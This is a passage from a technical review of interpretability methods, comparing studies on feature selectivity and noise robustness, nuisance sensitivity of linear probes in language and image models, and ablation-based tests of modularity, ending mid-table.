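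Leavitt and Morcos explain the two results by dimensionality, which they measured as the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance in a layer's activations. Less selective networks had higher-dimensional activations in the early layers of ResNet18 and throughout ResNet20. Perturbing an image also changed their activations along more dimensions, especially when the perturbation was adversarial. In their explanation, a random corruption spreads over many dimensions and mostly misses the ones the network relies on, but an attacker can target those directly.

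The measurements fit this account but don't test it, because the researchers never varied dimensionality independently of selectivity. Another result is hard to reconcile with the account. The outputs of the more selective networks changed less when the pixels changed slightly, as measured by the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input). Weak random noise should therefore disturb those outputs less, yet these networks did no better on corrupted images. They may have had narrower margins, or the corruptions may have been too strong for derivatives to predict their effect.

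### The case for specialised features

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, reached the opposite conclusion about random noise. They studied monosemantic features, meaning features that each respond to one concept. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained by contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same image. They obtained more specialised features in two ways:

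- Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) applies a ReLU to the network's output during training, so no feature can be negative and many are zero.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE), added to the ordinary network after training, keeps the 256 strongest features for each image and sets the others to zero.

They then fitted linear probes to the frozen features. In the first test, they replaced a share of the probe's training labels with random wrong ones and measured accuracy on correctly labelled images (all figures are percentages):

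| Wrong labels | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, SAE | CIFAR-100, NCL | ImageNet-100, ordinary | ImageNet-100, SAE | ImageNet-100, NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 52.8 | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 10 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| 30 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| 60 | 49.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 54.9 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| 90 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 45.0 | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |

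In the first version of the study, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ten label error rates on ImageNet-100. NCL's lead was 2.3 points at 10% wrong labels, 8.7 at 80% and 13.7 at 90%. The task is still solvable at 90%, because the correct label is about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one.

In the second test, they trained the probes on clean ImageNet-100 images and added Gaussian noise to the pixels of the test images:

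| Standard deviation of the noise | Ordinary | SAE | NCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| 0.2 | 58.8% | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| 0.4 | 42.9% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| 0.6 | 28.9% | 30.7% | 33.3% |

Uniform noise did less damage, and at the highest noise level the accuracies were 60.7%, 61.1% and 61.9%. On sketches, stylised images and a corruption benchmark, NCL scored about two points higher than the ordinary features, and the SAE less than one point higher.

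For the scarce-data results, Zhang and colleagues retrained the whole network with or without a ReLU on its output, rather than training probes. With 10% of the training images, accuracy was 52.9% with the ReLU and 49.2% without it. With all the images, it was 76.1% and 75.6%. When 90% of the labels were wrong, retraining gave 28.3% accuracy with the ReLU and 15.3% without it. A further experiment on a language model measured monosemanticity by the share of zero activations, and tested safety after fine-tuning rather than robustness to noise.

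### What the probe results depend on

It is unclear how specialised these features were. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the images that activate it belong to the most common class. On ImageNet-100 the average was 1.0% for the ordinary features, 7.2% for the SAE and 12.3% for NCL, all far below the 100% that a feature responding to only one class would score. With 100 equally common classes, any feature active on every image scores exactly 1%, even if it responds far more strongly to one class than to others. The ordinary features' low score may therefore only mean that they are rarely zero. Sparsity alone does not explain the higher scores, because a feature active on a random eighth of 5,000 images would score only about 2%.

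The comparison did not match sparsity. At most 256 of the SAE's 2,048 features were active on any image, while the ordinary features were dense, and the study had no control with equally sparse but mixed features. The widths may also have differed. The SAE is as wide as the network's final output, but the paper says only that the probes followed the frozen "backbone", which in a standard ResNet-18 ends in a layer of 512 neurons.

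The SAE comparison is easier to interpret than the NCL comparison because the SAE and the ordinary features come from the same network. Pixel noise reaches both in the same form, so the SAE's lead, at most 1.8 points under Gaussian noise, must come from how it re-encodes the activations. Setting weak features to zero could remove some of the noise, as a ReLU threshold can. NCL changes how the whole network is trained, so its larger lead may come from earlier layers that suppress noise better.

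Randomly rotating the NCL or SAE features would make each one respond to many classes, but a refitted probe would on average be just as accurate, because its weights would rotate with them. So unless the probe's training favoured individual features, the gains in the two tables can't depend on those features being specialised, and the ReLU and the SAE must have improved the geometry of the features as a whole.

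Zhang and colleagues also built a toy model in which a network stores either 20 of 40 concepts separately or more of them in superposition. A classifier then has to identify the strongest concept:

| Condition | Separate | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 50% | 58% |
| 90% wrong labels | 31% | 26% |
| Noise on the inputs | 19% | 16% |

This supports the idea that overlap makes a readout more fragile. However, each concept in this model is active 80% of the time. Superposition works best for concepts that are rarely active, so this setting produces unusually strong interference.

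Their theoretical argument is weaker. It uses two concepts, x₁ and x₂, and the label indicates whether x₁ is larger. The specialised feature is x₁ and the mixed one is x₁ − x₂. They score each feature by the distance between the two class averages, divided by the product of the classes' standard deviations, and prove that x₁ scores higher once at least 25% of the labels are wrong. But this score depends on the feature's units, so halving x₁ − x₂ would double its score. Dividing by the square root of that product instead cancels the units, and the mixed feature then leads by 0.88 to 0.65 at 25% wrong labels. The sign of x₁ − x₂ also always gives the correct label, while a threshold on x₁ alone is right at most 77% of the time. Random label errors below 50% do not move the best boundary.

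### Specialised features in language models

Tests on language models have not found the same advantage. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE features with five standard methods applied to ordinary activations, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. The comparison used 113 datasets, collected for the study, with yes-or-no labels such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes.

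To imitate a researcher's choice, they picked the best method for each dataset on validation data and scored it on test data. Adding SAE probes to the options did not raise average performance with any number of training examples from 2 to 1,024. They also compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression while raising the share of wrong labels from 0 to 50%. The SAE probe had no meaningful advantage at any level. It also often did worse on eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language.

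Differences in tuning may explain part of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths for logistic regression, and a well-chosen penalty already protects a probe against wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues trained their probes for a fixed 50 epochs and don't mention a similar search. The two studies also differ in the type of data, the number of classes and the number of features the probe could use, so the cause is still unknown.

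SAE features also vary in how specialised they are. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measured how specific features are to one concept and found that the most dominant quarter scored 61.8%, against 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it goes against the assumption that the most dominant features are the most specific.

By contrast, *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* reports that probes made of several experts, only some of which are active for each input, withstood noise in the features better than ordinary probes did. This experiment adds noise closer to where a probing test adds it, but it varies the structure of the probe, so it doesn't show whether specialised units in the network would help.

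### Averaging over tokens

Noise tests can also give high scores for reasons unrelated to specialisation. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* is an example, because the vectors it found to be robust were averages over many image tokens. The study replaced each token's vector e with

(1 − α)e + αn,

where n is Gaussian noise drawn separately for each token. At α = 0.8, the noise has four times the weight of the signal. Averaging over 100 tokens then divides the noise by 10 and preserves whatever the tokens share.

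In a simulation, the researchers averaged k noisy copies of a random vector and tried to identify the original among about a million candidates. Success depended more on k than on the number of dimensions. This would follow if the vectors have a fixed length, because adding dimensions then increases the noise as fast as it makes the candidates easier to tell apart. In that case, identification fails at an α of about 0.17 with a single copy and about 0.67 with an average of 100 copies.

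They then added the noise to the image tokens entering the language model in Phi-3.5, a vision-language model. The task was to infer a rule from example images and decide whether a new image follows it. These are the accuracies after fine-tuning with an objective that also rewards separable representations:

| α | Probe on averaged image vectors | Probe on averaged final-layer vectors | Model's own answers |
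|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| 0.4 | 72.0% | 76.2% | 75.2% |
| 0.6 | 71.8% | 62.6% | 62.2% |
| 0.8 | 71.0% | 50.0% | 13.1% |
| 1 | 53.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

At α = 0.8, the probe on the image vectors lost less than one point, but the model could hardly do the task. The probe averages the tokens before it classifies the image, so most of the noise cancels. The language model has to process each noisy token first, and a probe on its final layer scores no better than chance. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* did not compare specialised units with mixed ones, and averaging would cancel noise equally well in both.

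### What could reconcile the findings

The difference between random and worst-case disturbances explains why Leavitt and Morcos found opposite results for corruptions and attacks, but not why they disagree with Zhang and colleagues, since both studies tested random pixel noise.

The two studies may have measured different things. Suppose a unit has an average activity of 10 for dogs and 0.1 for every other class, and is never exactly zero. Its selectivity index is 0.98, close to the maximum, but it gets the minimum score of 1% on the measure that Zhang and colleagues used. Both measures also assess specialisation by class, not by concept. A unit that responds only to fur is specialised in the ordinary sense, but it would score as unspecialised on both because it is active for many kinds of animal. Penalising class selectivity may therefore still allow units to specialise in parts and textures.

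The studies also differ in which layers were changed. Leavitt and Morcos changed every convolutional layer, while Zhang and colleagues applied their constraint only to the output. Early layers may work better with features that many classes share, and class-specific features may help only near the output. In the early and middle layers, each unit's activation also passes through a ReLU before the network uses it. The rotation argument does not apply there, so the units' specialisation can affect robustness directly.

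Redundancy is another possible explanation, because a network that spreads information over many units may also keep more copies of it. Morcos and colleagues saw signs of this in networks trained with dropout. Memorising networks withstood the removal of units up to the fraction dropped in training and then failed quickly when more were removed, as expected if they had made only as many copies as training required. But redundancy does not easily explain the results of Leavitt and Morcos, whose less selective networks had higher-dimensional activations. Exact copies of a signal all lie along one direction, so they add no dimensions.

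| Possible explanation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Selectivity has opposite effects on random and worst-case disturbances | Leavitt and Morcos tested it in three image networks |
| Low selectivity dilutes random disturbances over more dimensions | Measured, but nobody has varied dimensionality on its own |
| The two measures of specialisation disagree | Untested: no study here applied both to the same network |
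| Specialisation helps in late layers and harms in early ones | Untested |
| Sparsity causes the gain, whether or not features are specialised | Untested: Zhang and colleagues had no sparse, mixed control |
| A well-tuned penalty removes the advantage under label noise | Indirect support from Kantamneni and colleagues |
| Redundancy causes the robustness | Shown for averaging over tokens, not for specialised or mixed units |
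| The effect depends on whether noise enters pixels, labels or activations | Untested for specialised against mixed units |

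## Changing another concept and watching the probe

Isotropic noise seldom moves an activation far along the direction of any particular concept. A more direct test of whether two concepts are stored separately is to change the second concept in the input, hold the probed concept fixed, and measure how much the probe's score changes. If the two are stored separately, the score should not depend on the second concept. This test requires labels or edited inputs for the second concept.

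### The interventional robustness score

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, turned this idea into a score for networks that encode images as a short list of features. They assume that factors such as shape and colour produce each image. Changing one factor does not change another, but the factors can be correlated because they share a cause. In their example, a robot learns from 3D-printed objects, and the printer can make certain shapes only in some colours.

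A feature that encodes shape should keep its value if someone repaints the object. The interventional robustness score measures this in four steps:

1. Set the target factor to one value and calculate the feature's average over all values of the other factors.
2. Set the nuisance factors to particular values as well and calculate the average again. The distance between the two averages is the post-interventional disagreement.
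3. Find the largest disagreement over all nuisance values, then average these maxima over the values of the target, weighted by how often each occurs.
4. Divide the result by the greatest distance that the feature moves from its overall average when every factor can vary, and subtract this ratio from 1.

A score of 1 means that the feature stays the same however the nuisance factors change. "Robustness" here means stability when other factors change, not tolerance of random noise. The averages in the first two steps cancel noise that is independent of the factors.

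For example, let a target T and a nuisance N each be +1 or −1, and let the feature be z = T + 0.5N. When T is 1, the average of z is 1 and setting N moves z to 1.5 or 0.5, so the disagreement is 0.5, as it is when T is −1. The overall average of z is 0, and z is at most 1.5 away from it, so the score is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67. In general, a feature T + αN scores 1/(1 + α) for positive α.

A researcher can estimate the score from labelled data without intervening, provided that the data include the relevant combinations of factors. Suppose that T and N agree in 90 of 100 inputs, half of them positive. Among the 50 inputs with T = 1, the plain average of z is 1.4, because N is usually 1 as well. Suter and colleagues correct this by giving common combinations less weight, so that the five inputs with N = −1 count as much as the 45 with N = 1, and the average returns to 1. Without the correction,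 the score would be 0.40 instead of 0.67. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors, but Suter and colleagues report that estimates usually work well for groups of up to three factors.

They applied the score to five image models, each of which had learned ten features from pictures of simple shapes. One feature was almost a linear function of the shape's size. It ranked in the top 18% by feature importance and the top 33% by mutual information, two common measures of disentanglement. But it ranked in the bottom 4% by interventional robustness, because changing the shape's position or orientation also changed the feature considerably. The other two measures did not detect this because they compare one feature with one factor at a time, and each of these effects was noisy and part of the harm came from their combination.

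*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) found that most disentanglement metrics have a weak or negative rank correlation with the interventional robustness score, even when the factors are independent. A high score on a standard metric therefore can't replace this test. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) includes the interventional robustness score among the four metrics behind its main ranking of models.

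The score also has weaknesses. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, found that it stays high for features that mix two factors. The formula above gives 0.5 even to a feature that depends equally on T and N. In the review, measuring only some of the factors also lowered the score, although the representation had not changed. The score rarely reaches 1 for continuous factors, because the estimate treats slightly different values in the same bin as equal.

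Random noise can lower the score in practice too. For noise-free benchmarks, Suter and colleagues offer a shortcut that uses individual feature values instead of the averages in step 2. *Measuring Disentanglement* starts with features that each encode one factor perfectly and replaces a growing share α of each with random noise. The score falls in a straight line. With the shortcut, the score should be about 1 − α, so a feature that is 40% noise would get about 0.6 even if it depended on no other factor. Anyone who uses the shortcut on noisy activations could mistake noise for entanglement.

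Suter and colleagues score individual features, so their result depends on the network's axes. If we treat a linear probe's output as the feature, the same score tests directions instead.

### Probes with equal accuracy and unequal dependence

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) applied the idea to probes on language models. The argument starts with two scores, T and T + αN, where T and N are now 0 or 1 and α lies between 0 and 1. The second score is at least 1 when T = 1 and at most α when T = 0. Both scores therefore rank all positive examples above all negative ones and have a perfect AUC, but only the second changes when N changes and T does not.

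Klein measured nuisance sensitivity by editing the text so that only the nuisance flipped. Sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. It is positive if the score moves in the direction suggested by the correlation in the training data. For T + αN, the sensitivity is α. A value of 0.5 means that flipping the nuisance moves the score half as far as changing the target would.

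The study covered four pairs of target and nuisance:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Sentiment about service | Sentiment about food | 86 of 210 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 |
| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | Presence of a negation | 834 of 1,427 |
| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | Writer refers to themselves | 736 of 1,083 |

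People had written the restaurant edits for an existing dataset, and a language model wrote the rest. It swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies. In the product reviews it replaced short phrases, for example "doesn't work" with "fails".

Two language models then judged each pair of texts without being told which text had been edited or what the edit was meant to change. Klein kept an edit only if both models marked the target as unchanged, with no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. The nuisance also had to flip, which Klein checked with a word list for the product reviews. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between classes.

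On restaurant reviews with human labels, the filter raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%, but the judges also rejected half of the correct ones. When Klein planted errors in accepted edits, both judges accepted at most 8% of the reversed opinions, but 52% to 88% of the changes to minor facts.

Klein used activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B at seven depths, averaged over the tokens of each text. Each setting had 70 standard probes, made by difference of means, logistic regression with five penalty strengths, and partial least squares, which combines a few directions related to the target. Klein trained them on data in which target and nuisance agreed in 90% of texts, and counted a probe as equivalent to the best one if the 90% interval for the difference in AUC lay within 0.01 of zero.

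| Setting | Model | Best AUC | Equivalent probes | Their nuisance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | Qwen | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Service and food | Gemma | 0.979 | 8 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09–0.42 |
| Occupation and gender | Gemma | 0.998 | 61 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment and negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Sentiment and negation | Gemma | 0.994 | 60 | 0.02–0.11 |
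| Sentiment and first person | Qwen | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11–0.22 |
| Sentiment and first person | Gemma | 0.994 | 49 | 0.06–0.25 |

Rewriting what a review says about the food moved the "service" score of some Qwen probes more than 80% of the way to the other class. The score of an equally accurate probe moved little more than half as far.

A probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how sensitive it was to the nuisance concept. Among probes within 0.05 of the best AUC, the rank correlation between AUC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for service and food in Gemma to +0.38 for occupation and gender in the same model. Responding properly to the target concept was not a reliable sign of low nuisance sensitivity either. The most accurate restaurant probes moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap when the service sentiment changed, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89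 across training sets.

### What makes a probe depend on the nuisance

Most of the dependence came from the correlation in the training data. When Klein retrained the probes on texts in which target and nuisance were independent, the sensitivity of the most accurate ones fell to within 0.08 of zero in the biographies and both product-review settings. For service and food in Qwen, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28.

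The product reviews show that a probe can become sensitive to another concept without a natural link between the two. Negations occur in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones, while first-person references are about equally common in both. Yet after training on artificially correlated data, median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. A probe can apparently pick up whatever predicts the label in its training set.

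The amount of correlation a probe tolerates seems to vary. Mueller and colleagues trained probes on their artificial sentences with different levels of correlation between pairs of concepts. The probes' scores tracked the true labels about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, but less well beyond that. Klein's correlated training set, in which target and nuisance agree in 90% of texts, has a correlation of 0.8.

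A researcher who has nuisance labels but no edited texts can still choose a better probe. Klein's most reliable criterion was the AUC on development texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. Klein also added 35 "erased" probes per setting, which first remove the directions along which activations differ with the nuisance when the target is fixed. The table gives the sensitivity of the probe that each rule selected:

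| Setting | Model | Highest AUC overall | Highest AUC on conflicting texts | Same rule, with erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Service and food | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Occupation and gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Occupation and gender | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment and negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
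| Sentiment and negation | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment and first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment and first person | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The gain came with little loss in average AUC, which fell by at most 0.012 with the standard probes and 0.007 with the erased ones. But the criterion works only alongside ordinary accuracy, because a probe that predicts the opposite of the nuisance label, regardless of the target, would score perfectly on conflicting texts.

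### Concept alignment in image models

Image probes have the same problem. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object to the image classifier ResNet50. For each object, they then trained a second probe, using the first probe's false positives as its positive examples. Although the second probe never saw the object, it reached an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the first. The two probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Much of what an ordinary probe detects may therefore be things that often appear with the object, such as grass and fences in pictures of horses.

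They proposed three measures of concept alignment, meaning how far a probe captures the intended concept:

- Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after random backgrounds replace the original ones.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from the part of the image where the object is.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe responds when the image is flipped, turned grey, given a new background or overlaid with Gaussian noise.

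These are results for three of the probes:

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to noise | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.978 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.963 | 0.908 |
| Trained on object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.986 | 0.990 |

All three probes look almost perfectly robust to noise, although their hard accuracy is not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The two measures do rank the probes in the same order, with the probe trained on outlines best and the difference of means worst. Noise robustness may therefore help compare probes on the same layer, but a high value is not evidence that a probe is well aligned.

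This is partly due to the scale of the robustness measure, which is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between the probe's direction and the change in the activation. The probed layer has about 100,000 numbers at the standard image size, so a change in a random direction would score about 0.997. For the logistic probe, the average absolute cosine is about nine times the chance level under image noise and about 25 times under a new background. The measure also ignores the size of the change, so a tiny disturbance and a large one can get the same score.

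### Strong decodability

The tests so far check that a probe's output stays the same when its concept does not change, but the output should also change when the concept does. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) distinguish weak from strong decodability. A concept is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new data similar to the training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it after someone changes the inputs that determine it.

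They studied π0.5, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe on the first layer of the network's language model predicted task progress, the fraction of the task's time still remaining, with an R² of 0.95. The researchers then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the same images. The robot in the recording was now making no progress on the stated task, but the probe's output hardly changed.

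They therefore trained a new probe at a middle layer to separate the original instruction from the altered one. It responded to the change, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33, partly because the researchers labeled every altered instruction as no progress. In the first five layers, probes trained this way could neither tell the instructions apart nor predict progress.

The right answer is debatable in this case. When the network received altered instructions in a fruit-picking task, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten attempts. A probe that ignores the altered word may therefore correctly identify the task the robot is performing.

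A good probe should respond to noise that changes the concept itself. In the same study, when the researchers disturbed the camera images, the robot stopped making progress and the predicted progress stalled too. For Gaussian noise, this stall separated disturbed runs from normal ones with an AUC of 0.963.

### Running the test

The following procedure combines these methods for a probe on a target with two values:

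1. List the nuisances that could predict the target in the training data, and measure how strongly each one does.
2. Build a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of target and nuisance.
3. Fit the probe twice, once on the data as they are and once on data in which target and nuisance are independent.
4. On the test set, measure accuracy overall, accuracy where target and nuisance disagree, and how well the probe's score predicts the nuisance when the target is fixed.
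5. Make edits that flip only the nuisance, in both directions. Add edits that flip the target, and placebo edits of similar size that flip neither.
6. Have judges who do not know the purpose of each edit check what changed, and report how many edits they rejected.
7. Run the original and edited inputs through the network, and divide the change in the probe's score by the gap between the target classes.
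8. Report the average change with its sign, the average absolute change, and the result for each direction of editing.

The last step matters because changes in opposite directions can cancel. For service and food in Qwen, the probes trained on independent data had a median signed sensitivity of 0.07 but a median absolute sensitivity of 0.25. The placebo edits gave 0.06, although they made smaller changes to the text than the food edits did.

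### Edits that change too much

An edit can change the target concept along with the nuisance concept. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also makes the opinion stronger. Klein found that negation edits moved the sentiment scores by a similar absolute amount regardless of how strongly negation and sentiment were correlated in training. A learned reliance on negation would have grown with that correlation, so the edits themselves probably caused much of the movement. Two further language models rated 12% to 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits as wrong.

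Some nuisances are hard to edit without changing something else. In a further experiment, Klein tried to swap the group mentioned in comments labelled for toxicity. The judges accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other, because changing the group often changes the claim. For example, a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple means something else if the couple is straight. Changing the background of an image causes a similar problem. A horse pasted into an unrelated scene is unlike anything in the probe's training data, so a drop in hard accuracy may partly reflect the strangeness of the image.

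Strict filtering creates a different bias, because the edits that pass may be unusual. On restaurant reviews, the sensitivity of the most accurate probes ranged from 0.26 to 0.89 on accepted edits and from 0.41 to 1.15 on all edits. The probes ranked similarly on both sets, so comparisons between probes are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

### Nuisances that nobody named

A probe can pass the test for one nuisance and still depend on another. In Klein's sentiment setting, testing only for negation would have revealed little problem, but probes for the same target readily learned to rely on first-person references when the training data made this possible.

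Some nuisances are hard to think of in advance. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mapped which parts of an image contributed to a probe's score and found that probes for buildings often responded to the upper corners. They suspect that the probes used the corners to detect sky, and so to tell outdoor scenes from indoor ones. A researcher could use such maps, or the images that a probe wrongly accepts, to find more nuisances before making any edits.

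### A mixed probe or a mixed network

If a probe responds to a nuisance, the cause may be the probe's training data, the arrangement of the activations, or both. A short calculation separates them. Suppose that target and nuisance have equal amplitude and that their directions u and v have length 1 and cosine c. If the two concepts have a correlation of r in the training data, the difference-of-means probe points along u + rv. Changing the target then moves its score in proportion to 1 + rc, and changing the nuisance moves it in proportion to c + r. The nuisance sensitivity is therefore

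(c + r)/(1 + rc).

| Cosine of the directions, c | Correlation in training, r | Nuisance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

A sensitivity of 0.80 can come from a network with orthogonal directions and a badly trained probe, or from a network with heavily overlapping directions and a probe trained on balanced data.

Klein confirmed both effects with artificial activations in 256 dimensions. With orthogonal directions, the sensitivity of the standard probes rose from about 0 to about 0.75 as the training data became correlated. With independent training data, sensitivity rose by between 0.83 and 0.87 as the overlap between the directions increased, while AUC changed by no more than 0.03. Overlap can therefore greatly change how a probe responds to the nuisance while barely affecting decodability.

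Ordinary held-out data have the same correlation between target and nuisance as the training data, so a noise test on them can favour the mixed probe over one that reads only the target. With orthogonal directions of amplitude 1, values of +1 and −1, and isotropic noise with s = 1, the target-only probe is right 84.1% of the time. The difference-of-means probe with r = 0.8 is right 88.4% of the time on test data with the same correlation, because it can also use the nuisance when noise obscures the target. On balanced test data, its accuracy drops to 74.1%.

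Retraining on independent data is the simplest way to find the cause. For service and food, this reduced the sensitivity of the selected logistic probe from 0.83 to 0.13 in Qwen and from 0.63 to 0.00 in Gemma, so most of the mixing was in the probes. However, the directions do overlap, and Klein measured a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 between the target direction and the food direction. This overlap roughly predicted how much the difference-of-means probe still responded to food after training on independent data. Erased probes trained on the same data had sensitivities of 0.02 and −0.01. The evidence for these two concepts therefore supports separable but not orthogonal directions.

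If every linear probe trained on independent data shows the same sensitivity, the layer itself is the more likely cause, at least for linear readouts. Even then, the result describes what a probe's score tracks in the input, and Klein does not extend it to what the model computes. Finding no sensitivity has the same limit. Mueller and colleagues' probes predicted other concepts only at chance, yet steering one feature in the same models often shifted several concepts.

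## Removing one part of the representation and checking the rest

A claim of modularity is about what a network can still do after one of its parts stops working. Editing an input only shows what a probe's score responds to, so researchers test the claim by removing part of the representation while the network runs. They then measure performance on one task the network should now fail and one it should still be able to do. Isotropic noise cannot replace this test because it disturbs every part at once.

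### A hierarchy of maps

Saha and colleagues turned the three levels of disentanglement into three sets of matrices. They multiply the activation h by a matrix Q and split the result into blocks,

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest),

where z_A should serve task A, z_B should serve task B, and z_rest holds everything else.

| Level | Permitted Q |
|---|---|
| Own neurons | Reorderings of the neurons |
| Orthogonal directions | Rotations |
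| Separable directions | Invertible matrices with a limited condition number |

A separation at one level also exists at the looser levels, because a reordering is a kind of rotation (possibly with a reflection) and a rotation is a kind of invertible matrix. The condition number is the most that Q stretches any direction divided by the least. It is 1 for reorderings and rotations, and about 11 for the map that separates sentiment and tense when their directions are 10 degrees apart. Without a limit on the condition number, Q could separate two tasks by magnifying directions that contain almost no activity.

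To learn Q, the researchers attach a linear readout to each of the first two blocks and train Q and both readouts together, so that z_A alone predicts the answers to task A and z_B alone predicts the answers to task B. They then run the network on new trials. At every time step, they compute Qh, set one block to zero, and multiply by Q⁻¹ to convert the result back to an ordinary activation.

The return step matters when directions overlap. Suppose the activation is au + bv, where u and v are the sentiment and tense directions, 10 degrees apart. Zeroing the sentiment block leaves bv, the contribution from tense. Subtracting the component along the sentiment probe's weight vector instead leaves (0.98a + b)v. A later layer that recovered b without error from the original activation would then recover 0.98a + b, which includes almost all of the sentiment value.

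### The dissociation index

Saha and colleagues summarise the four changes in accuracy in one number:

index = smaller intended drop − larger side effect,

or zero if this is negative. The intended drops are the loss on A when z_A is missing and the loss on B when z_B is missing. The side effects are the losses on the other task.

One of their experiments used ten recurrent networks with 256 tanh neurons each. The networks saw noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue told them which of the two to report. These are the average accuracies after a linear decomposition:

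| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Subtracting the larger side effect (3.6 points) from the smaller intended drop (31.4 points) gives an index of about 0.28. Chance accuracy is 50% here, so the index could not exceed about 0.37 unless the networks did worse than guessing. Index values from tasks with different chance levels are therefore not directly comparable. Reorderings and rotations gave an index near zero at every block size tested.

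The main comparison used networks trained on 11 tasks. The task pair with no shared computation consisted of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The researchers trained some networks with tanh neurons and others with softplus neurons, whose output is never negative. Both kinds exceeded 95% accuracy on every task.

| Decomposition | Index, tanh | Index, softplus |
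|---|---|---|
| Neurons sorted by which task they vary with | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Best reordering found | 0.08 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The tanh networks would appear non-modular if single neurons were tested, but a rotation separates their representations into parts that can fail separately. The softplus networks already have such parts at the level of neurons. Accuracy under isotropic noise is the same before and after a rotation, so it cannot be used to detect this difference. Both kinds of network had the same additive noise in their hidden states during training, so training noise does not explain the difference.

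The softplus index falls slightly when the search is widened from rotations to linear maps. Rotations are themselves linear maps, so the index could not fall if the search always found the best map. The training objective rewards blocks that are sufficient for their tasks and does not directly optimise the index on new trials. A low index therefore means that this search found no separation, but a better search might find one.

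Vardhan and Teja reported a dissociation between length and direction. The index does not apply to their result because they removed neither property and measured one task by loss and the other by accuracy.

### Vision and language models

For pretrained models, Saha and colleagues trained Q on examples that share one property and differ in the other. For image models, the examples were the same scene in different artistic styles and different scenes in the same style. For language models, they were paraphrases and sentences with the same grammatical template but different words.

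The evaluation used retrieval. Each test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style, and the researchers counted how many of these were among its 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The table shows how many times more matches the intended block found than the other block in Swin-Base, an image transformer:

| Decomposition | Style matches | Content matches |
|---|---|---|
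| Reordering | 1.1 | 1.0 |
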